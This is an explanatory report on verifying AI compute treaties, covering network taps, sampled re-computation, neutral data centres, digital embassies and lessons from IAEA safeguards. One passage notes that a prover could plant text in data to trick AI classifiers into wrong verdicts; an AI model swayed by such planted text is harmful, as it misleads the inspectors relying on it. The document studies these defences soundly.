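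Rerunning a modern AI model takes powerful chips, which are too complicated for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya proposes that each side put a small, simple computer in charge of a fast one. The fast computer receives the user's question but not the answer that the prover claims the model gave, so a saboteur who controlled it could not simply make it return that answer. The simple computer compares the fast computer's answer with the claimed one.

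The last row of the table is the weakest. The design removes the need for a chip that both sides trust, but both must still trust the arrangements for guarding the building. Guarding a building is a more familiar problem than finding sabotage in a chip, but it is still a large one if every big data centre needs its own guarded room full of equipment that the other side chose.

### How many records are enough?

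Inspectors could not repeat every computation, and they would not need to. The arithmetic is the same as for picking chips to inspect. If a share *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, the chance that none of the checked records is false is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier catches the cheat about 95% of the time.

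| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | over 99.99% |

The total number of records hardly affects how many need to be checked. In one of Cankaya's examples, a company with 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day. Checking 3,000 of them, or about one in six million, gives the same 95%.

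If 0.1% of records were false, that would still be 17 million requests a day, or the work of 200 chips if every request takes the same amount of computing. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, 200 chips would need about 145 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest of the proposed bans. One day's audit would miss every false record 5% of the time, but two days' audits would both do so only 0.25% of the time, and the cheat would have to escape 145. To have an even chance of escaping them all, it would have to keep its false records to about 1.6 in a million, which is the work of a third of one chip. Sampling is therefore very strong against cheating that continues over time and leaves records.

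Sampling also makes slow methods practical. A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. If the prover could supply one for each record the verifier picked, neither side would need the room full of checking computers. These proofs are slow to produce. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, so one chip can produce about 108 such proofs a day. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, or 0.05% of the company's 200,000, could produce about 11,000 a day. If all of those proofs were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, he expects each proof to take ten times as much computation, assuming the trend in smaller models continues.

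The formula makes several assumptions that a real prover would attack.

- **The prover cannot predict which records the verifier will pick.** The commitments help here, because the prover has to hand over the hashes before it learns which ones the verifier wants.
- **Each check finds a false record whenever there is one.** If a check succeeds only half the time, the effective share of false records falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. The chance of detection with 3,000 checks drops from 95% to 78%, and the verifier needs 6,000 to get back to 95%.
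- **Honest records always pass.** If one honest record in a thousand fails because of a technical fault, 3,000 checks produce about three false alarms a day, and somebody has to sort them from real violations.
- **Every workload leaves a record.** No amount of sampling will find a computation that the taps never recorded.

### Why a hidden cheat is easier to deter

Computer security specialists often say that a defender has to stop every attack, while an attacker has to succeed only once. This applies to an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed, such as a criminal gang in another country, which can fail a thousand times and keep trying.

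A state that has signed a treaty and wants to cheat is in a different position, because a single failure may expose it. Cankaya borrows the term "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for someone who will cheat only while expecting to remain undetected. Such a party has no reason to cheat if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Suppose a state values the gain from cheating at 10 and would lose 100 if the others found out. A chance of detection above 10% is then enough to deter it. The verifier can also combine several imperfect checks, so that a cheating state has to get past all of them every time. The verifier would notice if the state switched off the taps and the hashes stopped, so the state would have to make the taps keep producing believable hashes.

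The argument is sound, but it depends on the numbers. If a state believes that a secret AI system would give it lasting military superiority, it might value the gain at 98, in which case even a 95% chance of detection would not deter it. How much a state loses by getting caught also depends on how other states respond, and it may lose little if it can blame an equipment fault. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides test the system beforehand to learn which faults are normal, and agree on how an investigation should proceed. He also notes that a state can build a copy of the system, practise on it in secret, and attack the real one only when it is fairly sure of success.

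The argument does not apply to a state that is willing to break the treaty openly, because that state could expel the inspectors and train whatever it liked.

### Work that leaves no record

The design assumes that data can enter or leave the monitored servers only through a tapped cable. An earlier research note by Cankaya, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, shows that taps on the cables between racks record everything sent from one rack to another but miss what chips in the same rack send each other. This gap is tolerable if the results can't get out, but the prover might try to send them as radio signals or as small changes in the current on the power lines.

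Cankaya thinks that filters, enclosures and jamming could hold these hidden channels below a few kilobits per second, but that reducing them to zero would be much harder. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter is a terabyte of data, which would take about 250 years to move at one kilobit per second. Servers cooperating on a large training run exchange far more data than that.

Inspectors could also erase the chips' memory from time to time, so that nobody could build up a secret model there. The engineering firm Amodo Design explains the method in *Memory Wipes* and has tried it on a tray of H200s, another Nvidia AI chip. The verifier sends enough random numbers to fill the memory and then asks for them back. The prover can return them all only if it has stored them all, which leaves no room for anything else. In practice, a small part of the memory may be impossible to wipe.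 Cankaya expects that wiping a group of servers would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the built-in disks.

That may be too slow. The post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives three standards, and its author would want a system to meet at least one of them before relying on it to slow training substantially:

- proof that the declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computation;
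- memory wipes every few minutes;
- repeated computations strict enough to cut the hidden channel in the servers' output to below 0.01% of its capacity.

When the post appeared, no later than April 2026, its author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

Analog sensors could help with the first standard. If the declared workloads should have drawn 8 megawatts and the chips drew 10, the prover would have to explain the difference. Such measurements are easier to accept because they reveal little about the content of the work, but this also makes them easier to fool, since a prover could try to run its training in a pattern that looks like inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current flowing into an H200, taken with equipment that Amodo provided. A related set of recordings includes training hidden inside declared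 inference, which is the case that matters most for a treaty.

### When the same computation gives two answers

Step 8 assumes that repeating an honest computation gives the same result. AI chips do not guarantee this, because they round numbers as they go, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds 4 + 4 first and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A language model does billions of such additions for each word, and a small difference can occasionally change which word it picks.

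A cheater can hide messages in small differences if the verifier ignores them, but a verifier that treats every difference as a violation will accuse honest companies.

Cankaya proposes that the prover record everything that affects the rounding, including the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions and how the work was divided among the chips. During inference, the only factor that keeps changing is how many requests the chip handles together, which the prover can log as a single number. He has exactly reproduced the results of a small model, Qwen3 4B, with a program that imitates the chip's rounding. The program is a proof of concept, and he did not try to make it fast. At the AViD workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented another prototype that addresses the problem. A method called DiFR instead tests statistically whether the differences are small enough to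 be benign.

Most of this work concerns inference. That is enough to check a rule that allows a data centre to do only inference, because the verifier just has to confirm that all the traffic comes from inference. A rule that allows training up to a limit is harder to check. The chips in a training run exchange far more data, so the taps must either surround the whole cluster or handle much faster connections inside it. The AViD report lists evidence about training, such as how much computation a run used, as a direction for future research.

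### Leaks and judgement

The prover's secrets are most at risk in the room with the checking computers, because equipment the verifier chose processes unencrypted data there. A hidden channel of one kilobit per second would be far too slow to steal a large model, but it could leak a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method in 80 seconds. Cankaya accepts that even a few bits could matter here, and proposes guarding the room much more strictly than the rest of the data centre. This is feasible because the room might hold only three racks.

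The design has one built-in leak. If the verifier programs its computer to give a wrong verdict, the computers disagree and no result leaves the room. The verifier can see this failure, which gives it one bit of information from its computer. The two sides would have to agree on how many such failures they will tolerate.

Confirming that the prover ran an approved model takes a simple comparison, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone prepare a cyberattack takes judgement. Human reviewers couldn't read thousands of conversations a day without defeating the purpose of keeping them secret. Cankaya suggests that AI systems read the conversations inside the isolated room and report only a verdict. Researchers have built early versions, including one that distinguishes training from inference using a chip's power use, temperature and similar readings. But a prover could plant text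 in the data that tricks such a system into giving the wrong verdict. Until engineers solve that problem, the method is better suited to rules about which model ran than to rules about how people used it.

### The prototypes of 2026

Many of the parts needed already exist. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 specialised network devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp trading traffic, and US telephone and internet companies use taps to carry out legal wiretaps. None of these systems has to withstand a hostile state that owns the building, but two groups have begun working towards systems that could.

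Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. The pilot would test the central part of Cankaya's design, which is recording the traffic and repeating some of the computations. Amodo describes the system as still in development.

The other project focuses on attacks. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an installation at a government-funded research institute, on two servers with eight H100s each that the institute uses for real work. Lucid wants to verify three things: where the chips are, how their owner uses them and which model they have loaded. To verify the model, it relies on confidential computing, which still requires trust in the chip maker.

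Lucid builds the system and the institute tries to break it, using its own test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. The two have agreed to publish failures as well as successes. The attacks include faking the chips' signed statements, falsifying the power readings and sending data out by hidden routes. The 18-month project aims, among other things, to detect any unauthorised move of the chips and to estimate the amount of computation from power use to within 10%.

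The independent attackers are the most valuable part of the project. Lucid cites an Amodo assessment that found good progress on the basic algorithms for repeating computations, but not on most of the work of turning them into a secure installation. Amodo rated the security of the checking computers, the correct installation of taps and the physical protection of sites as not on track. Attack tests on systems that repeat computations had not begun.

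Lucid says that its system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. If power readings only meet the 10% error target, the error is equivalent to the work of fewer than two chips in a group of 16, but 10,000 chips at a site with 100,000. Those 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, so power readings of that accuracy could not rule out a forbidden run without support from the other checks.

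## Why place part of the checking in a neutral country?

Whoever controls the building where a developer's secret data is checked has the best chance of tampering with the computers that do the checking. Cankaya would put these computers in the prover's own data centre. Harack and colleagues would put them in a neutral data centre, a kind of facility that does not exist yet. A neutral state or an international institution would run it, and both the prover and the verifier would inspect and monitor it.

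The argument for using a third country is that hosting the checks would give either side an advantage at the other's expense. If the United States hosted the checks on Chinese models, it would worry less about faked results, but China would worry more about theft. If China hosted them, the United States would worry about the security of its tests and the honesty of the results. A neutral site leaves both sides with some risk, but neither controls the site. Harack and colleagues think it may be among the best options overall, and several of their schemes depend on it.

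### What happens to the data

Suppose an agreement forbids training on certain biological sequence data, and China wants to check a model that an American company has trained.

1. While the model trains, equipment in the company's data centre makes hashes of the code, the data and the results. Both governments keep the hashes.
2. China prepares its tests. It keeps some of them secret, because a company that knew the questions could teach its model to give innocent answers.
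3. The company sends the original data to the neutral site in encrypted form. If the site has no outside connection, couriers can carry the data and the decryption keys separately.
4. Computers at the site check the delivered data against the hashes.
5. The computers run China's tests on the American data. Confidential computing hides each side's material from the other.
6. Both governments receive the result, which can be as short as "pass" or "fail".
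7. The site deletes the data in a way that both sides can verify.

In step 5, the company has to give a program it cannot fully read access to its most valuable property. To make this acceptable, each side would read the other's code before it runs. The company could also use its own software to check the hidden parts for anything that might smuggle data out. Both governments would still have to trust the chip maker, but they may find this easier to accept for a few machines in a jointly guarded building than for every AI chip in a country.

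If software cannot settle a question, Harack and colleagues suggest using human assessors. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. An assessor at the neutral site would see only what the prover had agreed to show, and would report one bit per judgement, perhaps with a flag that both sides can see from outside the building. Because nobody can wipe an assessor's memory, the parties might ban assessors from working for any state or leading AI company for several years afterwards. In an extreme case, assessors might have to live at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

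The method only suits rules that software can test on recorded data. It also works less well for AI systems that use the internet, because information could pass in or out through the websites they visit.

### Who controls the building?

The prover and the verifier would control the site jointly, with layered security checks. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. As a second barrier, the site could encrypt every outgoing file with one key from each side, so that neither side could read a stolen copy alone. A neutral party could hold a third key.

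Each side might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device at the site that can store data, without asking the other, to protect its secrets if somebody attacks the building. A prover could abuse this right by wiping the machines whenever a test seemed to be going badly. The evidence would survive, because the prover still has the original data at home and the verifier still has the hashes, so the site could repeat the test. The agreement would need to set a deadline for the repeat and treat a refusal as a failed check.

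Cutting the site off from all outside networks would make it safer but joint control harder, because each side wants to watch the building from home, and cameras and sensors are of little use if they cannot send data out. Harack and colleagues leave this problem open.

### A small checking site or a large shared one

The modest version of the neutral data centre would only do verification, and it could be small. The company in the previous section uses 200,000 chips to answer 17 billion requests a day. Repeating 3,000 of those requests would take one chip less than an hour if the repeat ran as efficiently as the original. In practice the site would need more than one chip, because a large model doesn't fit on one and exact repetition is slower. Checking training would take still more chips. Even so, the equipment would fill a few racks and would not need a power station.

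In the ambitious version, the parties would also train and run their own models on neutral soil. The data would then never have to leave the building for a check, and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. The verifier would probably trust a neutral site more than one the prover runs. A state that abandoned the agreement could also lose the chips it had placed there, which would give it a reason to stay. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move their compute gradually and at the same pace, so that the agreement would become harder to leave over time.

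That pledge would give a state a reason to stay in the agreement, but it would do little to stop a state that left from doing what the agreement forbade. Suppose a state owns a million AI chips and puts 400,000 of them in a neutral country. If it leaves, it loses 40% of its computing power, which would hurt it in a long competition. But at the rate used in earlier examples, its remaining 600,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days, compared with three days for the full million. The state would have to keep fewer than 8,000 chips at home for that run to take a year.

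Few countries could easily host such a site. At one kilowatt per chip, 400,000 chips need about 400 megawatts, and a matching contribution from the other side would double that. The rivals would also have to decide whether to contribute equal numbers of chips or equal shares of the chips they own, which could be very different amounts.

### Licences and joint hardware tests

Under some proposals, chips would need a digital licence to work at full capability. Harack and colleagues describe three possibilities for who would issue these licences.

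| Who issues the licences | What happens if the prover leaves | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The prover, while the verifier watches | It keeps using all its chips | Leaving costs it nothing |
| The verifier | Its chips may stop working | The verifier could withhold licences for unrelated reasons |
| Several parties, each holding a key | Its chips may stop working | Key holders can block licences, and an attacker can destroy keys |

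The third arrangement has an obvious place for neutral states, but much depends on the voting rule. Suppose two rivals and three neutral states hold one key each. If a licence needs all five keys, every holder has a veto, and destroying a single key stops all future licences. If any three keys are enough, the system still works if two are lost, but one rival could override the other's objection and license its own training run with the help of two neutral states. Few governments would accept that unless they trusted the neutral states deeply.

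A hardware verification facility would let both sides test equipment together. For example, if the verifier builds a network tap for the prover's data centre, the prover will want to examine it before installation. The verifier may then suspect that the prover has altered it, and if the verifier takes it back for another test, the prover will have the same suspicion. A joint test would avoid this problem because both sides could watch it. The facility would not have to be in a neutral country, but a neutral location would have the same advantage for testing hardware as it does for data.

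The neutral facility might even help with military computers, whose location a state wants to hide. Engineers from both sides would inspect a shipping container full of AI chips at the facility and seal it. The owner could then take it anywhere, while sensors inside kept reporting that nobody had opened it. If the sensors lost contact for too long, the owner would have to bring the container back. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative and describe a way the verifier could locate the container. The verifier could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and note exactly when the sensors registered it. A few such events would reveal the container's location. Broken chips would be another problem, because the owner could not replace them without another visit to the facility.

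### What could go wrong?

The host could seize the site. The parties could guard a neutral data centre as states usually guard their own embassies, but a host willing to use force could take either. If its soldiers arrived before anyone had wiped the machines, the host could capture secrets from both great powers. Even without force, it decides which people and equipment reach the building and can monitor signals coming out of it.

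Harack and colleagues see no reason to think that a neutral data centre would give its host much diplomatic or military power, apart from any that comes from the information at the site. This is plausible for a few racks of checking computers, which the parties could replace elsewhere, but less so for hundreds of megawatts of other countries' chips. Even if those chips had locks that disabled them after a seizure, their owners would still have lost them. Using sites in several countries would reduce any one host's power and allow a second site to repeat a disputed check.

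The parties may also attack the site or bribe somebody who works there. Harack and colleagues rely on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and others at RAND, a US research organisation. The report concluded that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. No civilian AI data centre is thought to be secure against a serious attack by such a state, and making one secure would take years. A neutral site would be an especially attractive target because it would handle secrets from many developers. It might be easier to protect, though, since it could be small and disconnected and would have no customers to serve.

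Neutrality does not solve this problem, because a neutral country's engineers have no better defence against American or Chinese hackers than anyone else, and a small country may have fewer people to develop one. Even so, Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start now, and they see whether such a site can work as a crucial question for the future of AI verification. A trial site that handled only harmless data would be a sensible way to find out. Converting an existing building might be quicker than building a new one, but inspectors would have to search all of it for hidden devices.

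### What if the data stay at home?

Cankaya's rival design keeps confidential data inside the prover's facility, so it needs no neutral data centre. A government that treats its best models as military secrets would probably find this design easier to accept.

If every large data centre had its own checking room, equipment supplied by a rival would be handling secrets in hundreds of buildings, all of which would need guarding. Cankaya acknowledges that each additional room is another place where information could leak to the verifier. He leaves open whether separate rooms or a few shared sites would be safer.

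Neutral states could still help under Cankaya's design, for example by supplying the third set of checking computers, alongside those of the prover and the verifier. A neutral state that bought the same equipment as one of the rivals would add little, because an attack on one set might work on both. The state would need to make only the simple computer that supervises a fast one, not its own AI chips. But Cankaya advises each party to trust only chips made in its own country, and even a simple chip could be hard for a small state to make.

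Neutral inspectors could also join the mixed teams that guard the checking rooms. Keeping one guard on duty day and night takes about five employees, so placing one neutral guard in each of 1,000 rooms would require about 5,000 people. On that assumption, the design without a neutral data centre would need far more neutral staff than the design with one. Cameras and sensors could replace some of these guards.

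A neutral laboratory would be cheaper to provide. Thoroughly inspecting the system's optical parts may destroy them, so Cankaya wants parts that inspectors can replace and take to a laboratory at short notice.

Finally, somebody has to decide why a check failed. The cause could be cheating, a bug in the checking software or a memory error caused by a cosmic ray. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. He envisages an investigation that would reveal more data at each stage until it could determine the cause. Neutral experts could look at material that the prover would never show its rival, but it would be as hard to stop them from disclosing what they had seen as it would be with the human assessors at a neutral data centre.

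### What legal status would the site need?

The closest existing model is the digital embassy, a facility that hosts a country's data or computing abroad under that country's own law. Estonia pioneered the idea after large cyberattacks in 2007 showed how much it depended on its online public services. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to host government data there. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026), a data centre in Betzdorf holds Estonia's land, population and business registers and its state gazette. The data centre's protection follows the spirit of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the treaty that shields embassies. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

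Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss state secretary for foreign affairs, compared digital embassies to physical ones at a meeting in Davos in January 2026, which Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) summarises. A host state may not enter an embassy or read its documents and archives, and a digital embassy would protect data in the same way. Fasel wanted a kind of Vienna Convention for digital embassies, so that countries would not have to work out every agreement from scratch. He also presented Switzerland as a suitable host.

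A voluntary framework followed in May, in the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). It covers political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. Several of its recommendations would suit a verification site:

- the operator logs every request for access by the host or anyone else;
- an independent body, such as a joint commission, regularly reviews audit results and important changes;
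- the parties prepare and test a plan for moving out;
- the host may not squeeze out its guests when its own demand for computing rises.

Countries can create the legal status by treaty, as Estonia and Luxembourg did, or through the host's domestic law. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that allows foreign law to apply inside designated cloud facilities, and Saudi Arabia has drafted a broader law of this kind. The World Economic Forum notes that a domestic law can be quicker to implement. But a host can repeal its own law without another country's consent, so a treaty looks better for a site that has to survive a crisis between great powers.

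Estonia is the only guest at its digital embassy in Luxembourg, and the two countries trust each other. The World Economic Forum suggests that governments setting up digital embassies start with political allies. A neutral data centre would instead have two guests who distrust each other, so neither guest's law could govern the whole site. The treaty setting up the centre would have to protect inspectors from arrest and stop local courts from ordering anyone to hand over data. It would also have to recognise each side's right to wipe the machines and say who gets the equipment if the agreement ends. Nobody has yet tried such an arrangement for AI.

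### What would a host need?

The arguments above suggest six criteria for a host state.

- **Independence from both sides.** The host should not be strongly aligned with either rival. Military neutrality may not be enough if the country depends on one of them for technology or trade.
- **Resistance to pressure.** It must be able to refuse if one side asks it to keep out the other's inspectors, cut the power or copy the data.
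- **Security.** It needs to protect the site against the best intelligence services in the world, including those of the parties. Nobody has shown that this is possible for an AI data centre.
- **Power and chips.** A small checking site needs little of either. A large shared one needs hundreds of megawatts, and the World Economic Forum also counts land, water and scarce AI chips among the main obstacles to large data centres. If the chips come from one of the rivals, that rival could stop deliveries.
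- **Skilled staff.** The host needs people who understand both AI and hardware security, and whom both sides will allow near their secrets.
- **Legal immunities.** Its parliament and courts must accept a building that they cannot search, and the protection has to last through changes of government.

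## What do nuclear safeguards teach?

Inspectors from the Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have been checking nuclear sites since 1962 to verify that states do not divert uranium and plutonium to weapons. The measures they use are called safeguards. Both materials have ordinary uses in power stations and laboratories, much as AI chips do in business, so the inspectors mostly visit sites that nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

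*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws lessons for AI from the history of nuclear verification. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on very large training runs would be no harder than what states have already managed with nuclear weapons. The preparation would be considerable, because engineers would have to find ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and states would have to set up a limited system early and expand it later.

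### How the IAEA checks a country

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, obliges states without nuclear weapons never to acquire them and to let the IAEA apply safeguards. Each state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In outline, it works like this:

1. The state declares its nuclear facilities and hands over their floor plans. Inspectors compare the plans with the building, both during and after construction.
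2. The operators keep accounts of the material in each part of a plant, and the state reports them to the IAEA.
3. Inspectors count the containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory.
4. Between visits, seals and cameras guard the stored material. If the seals are intact and the cameras show that nobody has touched it, the inspectors can rely on their last count.
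5. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and have the dust analysed. These environmental samples can contain particles of uranium or plutonium that the state's declaration does not explain.
6. The IAEA asks the state about any discrepancy and may repeat the measurements. Once a year it publishes a conclusion for each state.

These safeguards are fairly cheap. Baker puts the IAEA's 2022 verification budget at about $150 million, which would buy fewer than 5,000 H100s at the price given earlier. On that budget, the agency carries out roughly 2,900 inspections a year and checks 25,000 seals.

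The yearly conclusion depends on how much inspectors are allowed to see. The IAEA draws the "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, only for states that have also accepted the wider inspection powers described below (IAEA 2022, the agency's glossary of safeguards terms). Reaching it can take years. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had accepted those powers.

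### Turning a promise into a sampling plan

A promise not to build a bomb gives an inspector nothing to measure. The IAEA therefore works with a quantity and a deadline.

The significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for processing losses. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists it as 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some critics consider these figures two to eight times too high.

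The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should detect that nuclear material is missing. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA assumes the state has already built and tested every other part of the bomb, so it only needs time to convert the stolen material into the nuclear part. The goal is usually one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

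For the most sensitive material, the agency wants a 90–95% chance of detection. Suppose a plant stores 800 kg of plutonium in 400 cans of 2 kg each, and the state wants to steal 8 kg.

| How the state takes 8 kg | Shortfall per affected can | Cans to check for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| It empties 4 cans | 2 kg | 175 |
| It takes a tenth of the contents of 40 cans | 200 g | 22 |
| It takes a hundredth of the contents of all 400 cans | 20 g | 1, if the measurement is precise enough |

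Inspectors therefore run a quick test on many cans and a precise one on a few, all chosen at random. Their workload depends largely on the size of the significant quantity. If the critics are right that 2 kg is enough for a bomb, the thief needs to empty only one can, and inspectors would have to check 360 of the 400 to have the same chance of finding it.

### A significant quantity of compute

No treaty has defined a significant quantity of compute. For a rough estimate of inspection costs, Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. He has to give a period because the compute used in a training run depends on the number of chips multiplied by the time they run.

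One possible definition of a significant quantity starts from a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. At the rate used in earlier examples, a chip performs about 2.4 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP in a week, so a run that reaches the cap takes about 413,000 chip-weeks. Suppose inspectors check the registry every 13 weeks, and governments want another 13 weeks to respond if chips are missing. A forbidden run must then take at least 26 weeks, so a cheat must have no more than about 16,000 chips. The significant quantity would be 16,000 H100-equivalents, with a timeliness goal of 13 weeks.

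If each of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents were a single chip, inspectors would have to examine about 2,900 chips in each round to have a 90% chance of detecting that 16,000 were missing. That is about 12,000 chips a year. Baker estimates that the IAEA examines around 165,000 seals and other items a year, so the task looks manageable.

But this quantity would shrink as algorithms improve. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, the negotiators lower the cap to match, and the stock of chips stays the same.

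| Years after signing | Significant quantity (chips for 26 weeks) | Chips to examine each year | Time in which 16,000 chips could finish the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 12,000 | 26 weeks |
| 1 | 5,300 | 35,000 | 9 weeks |
| 2 | 1,800 | 105,000 | 3 weeks |
| 3 | 590 | 316,000 | 1 week |

The negotiators could instead leave the quantity at 16,000 and require more frequent counts, but by the third year that would mean counting twice a week.

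The counting remains practical for some time. Even in the third year, inspectors would examine only about twice as many items as the IAEA does. Finding hidden sites becomes impractical much sooner, because after one year the significant quantity is below the 10,000 chips that satellites can reliably detect. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would start stricter than anything in the table. Its significant quantity would be about 160 chips, and inspectors would have to examine 1.2 million a year.

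Nuclear inspectors have had no comparable problem. Their figure for the amount of plutonium needed to make a bomb may be too high, but nobody expects the amount needed to fall by two-thirds every year.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Under comprehensive safeguards agreements, inspectors checked the sites a state had declared but had very little power to look for others. The negotiators knew about this gap, and Baker collects several explanations from experts for why they accepted it. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and they doubted that most states could build a complete set of nuclear facilities on their own. They also thought governments would never let inspectors go wherever they liked, and had no good method for finding hidden sites.

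Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to its declared facilities while under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The programme was discovered only in 1991, after a US-led coalition had defeated Iraq in the Gulf War, and by then it had come close to producing a bomb. Iraq had also planned to take uranium from a reactor under safeguards, but gave up when coalition bombs happened to destroy equipment it needed for the next step. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities while under comprehensive agreements.

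After Iraq, the IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, such as environmental sampling. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a second agreement with each state. A state that signs this second agreement must also declare its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories, its closed nuclear sites and any nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice. The notice for ordinary inspections drops from 24 hours to two. Inspectors can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country, although a state that cannot grant access may offer a nearby location instead.

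The Additional Protocol did not make the IAEA good at finding secret sites on its own. Baker counts four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and the Syrian tip came after Israel had bombed the reactor. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council. Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards in states with an Additional Protocol, but he calls the protocol nearly untested because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under one.

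Most proposals for verifying compute are biased towards declared sites, as nuclear safeguards were in 1990. An equivalent of the Additional Protocol would require states to declare the suppliers of chip-making machines and data centre equipment, and give inspectors access to suspicious buildings at short notice. Baker includes both ideas in a hypothetical scheme for tracking AI chips.

It would be better to include powers like those in the Additional Protocol in the first compute treaty than to add them after a scandal, because each state had to ratify the Protocol separately and many still have not. The IAEA could adopt other changes, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote, and these spread much faster. A compute treaty could let its members vote to cover new types of equipment or site. Some governments would object that a majority could use the same procedure to weaken inspections,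 as nuclear negotiators also feared.

### North Korea and Iran

Soon after North Korea accepted comprehensive safeguards, inspectors discovered that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Diplomats spent years trying to stop its nuclear programme, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. That would be far too long in a compute treaty if the departing state kept control of its chips, because a million H100-equivalents could complete about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. A compute treaty would have to make the chips hard to use as soon as a state gave notice.

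Iran has remained in the treaty but shut out most inspections. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which the Iranian news site Tabnak presents as the text of an IAEA report, gives the sequence of events. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. Another war began in February 2026.

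The situation had hardly improved by 13 November 2026, when the IAEA circulated its latest report. Inspectors could not say where Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). At 60% enrichment, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA had not verified it for over a year, which exceeds even the agency's most lenient timeliness goal of twelve months. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports. In the same month the board referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years.

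Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran declared the plant one day before they were due to visit, and that the bombing began on the day of the planned visit. The IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted uranium, though it does not claim that Iran has done so. Under its rules, being unable to rule out diversion is enough to report a state to the Security Council.

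The IAEA has lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's uranium, the unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on earlier counts. If Iran lets them back in, they can weigh the remaining uranium and work out how much is missing. A similar gap in compute monitoring would be permanent, because a chip keeps no record of the jobs it ran last year. Inspectors who returned after 17 months could count the chips but could not reconstruct what the chips had run.

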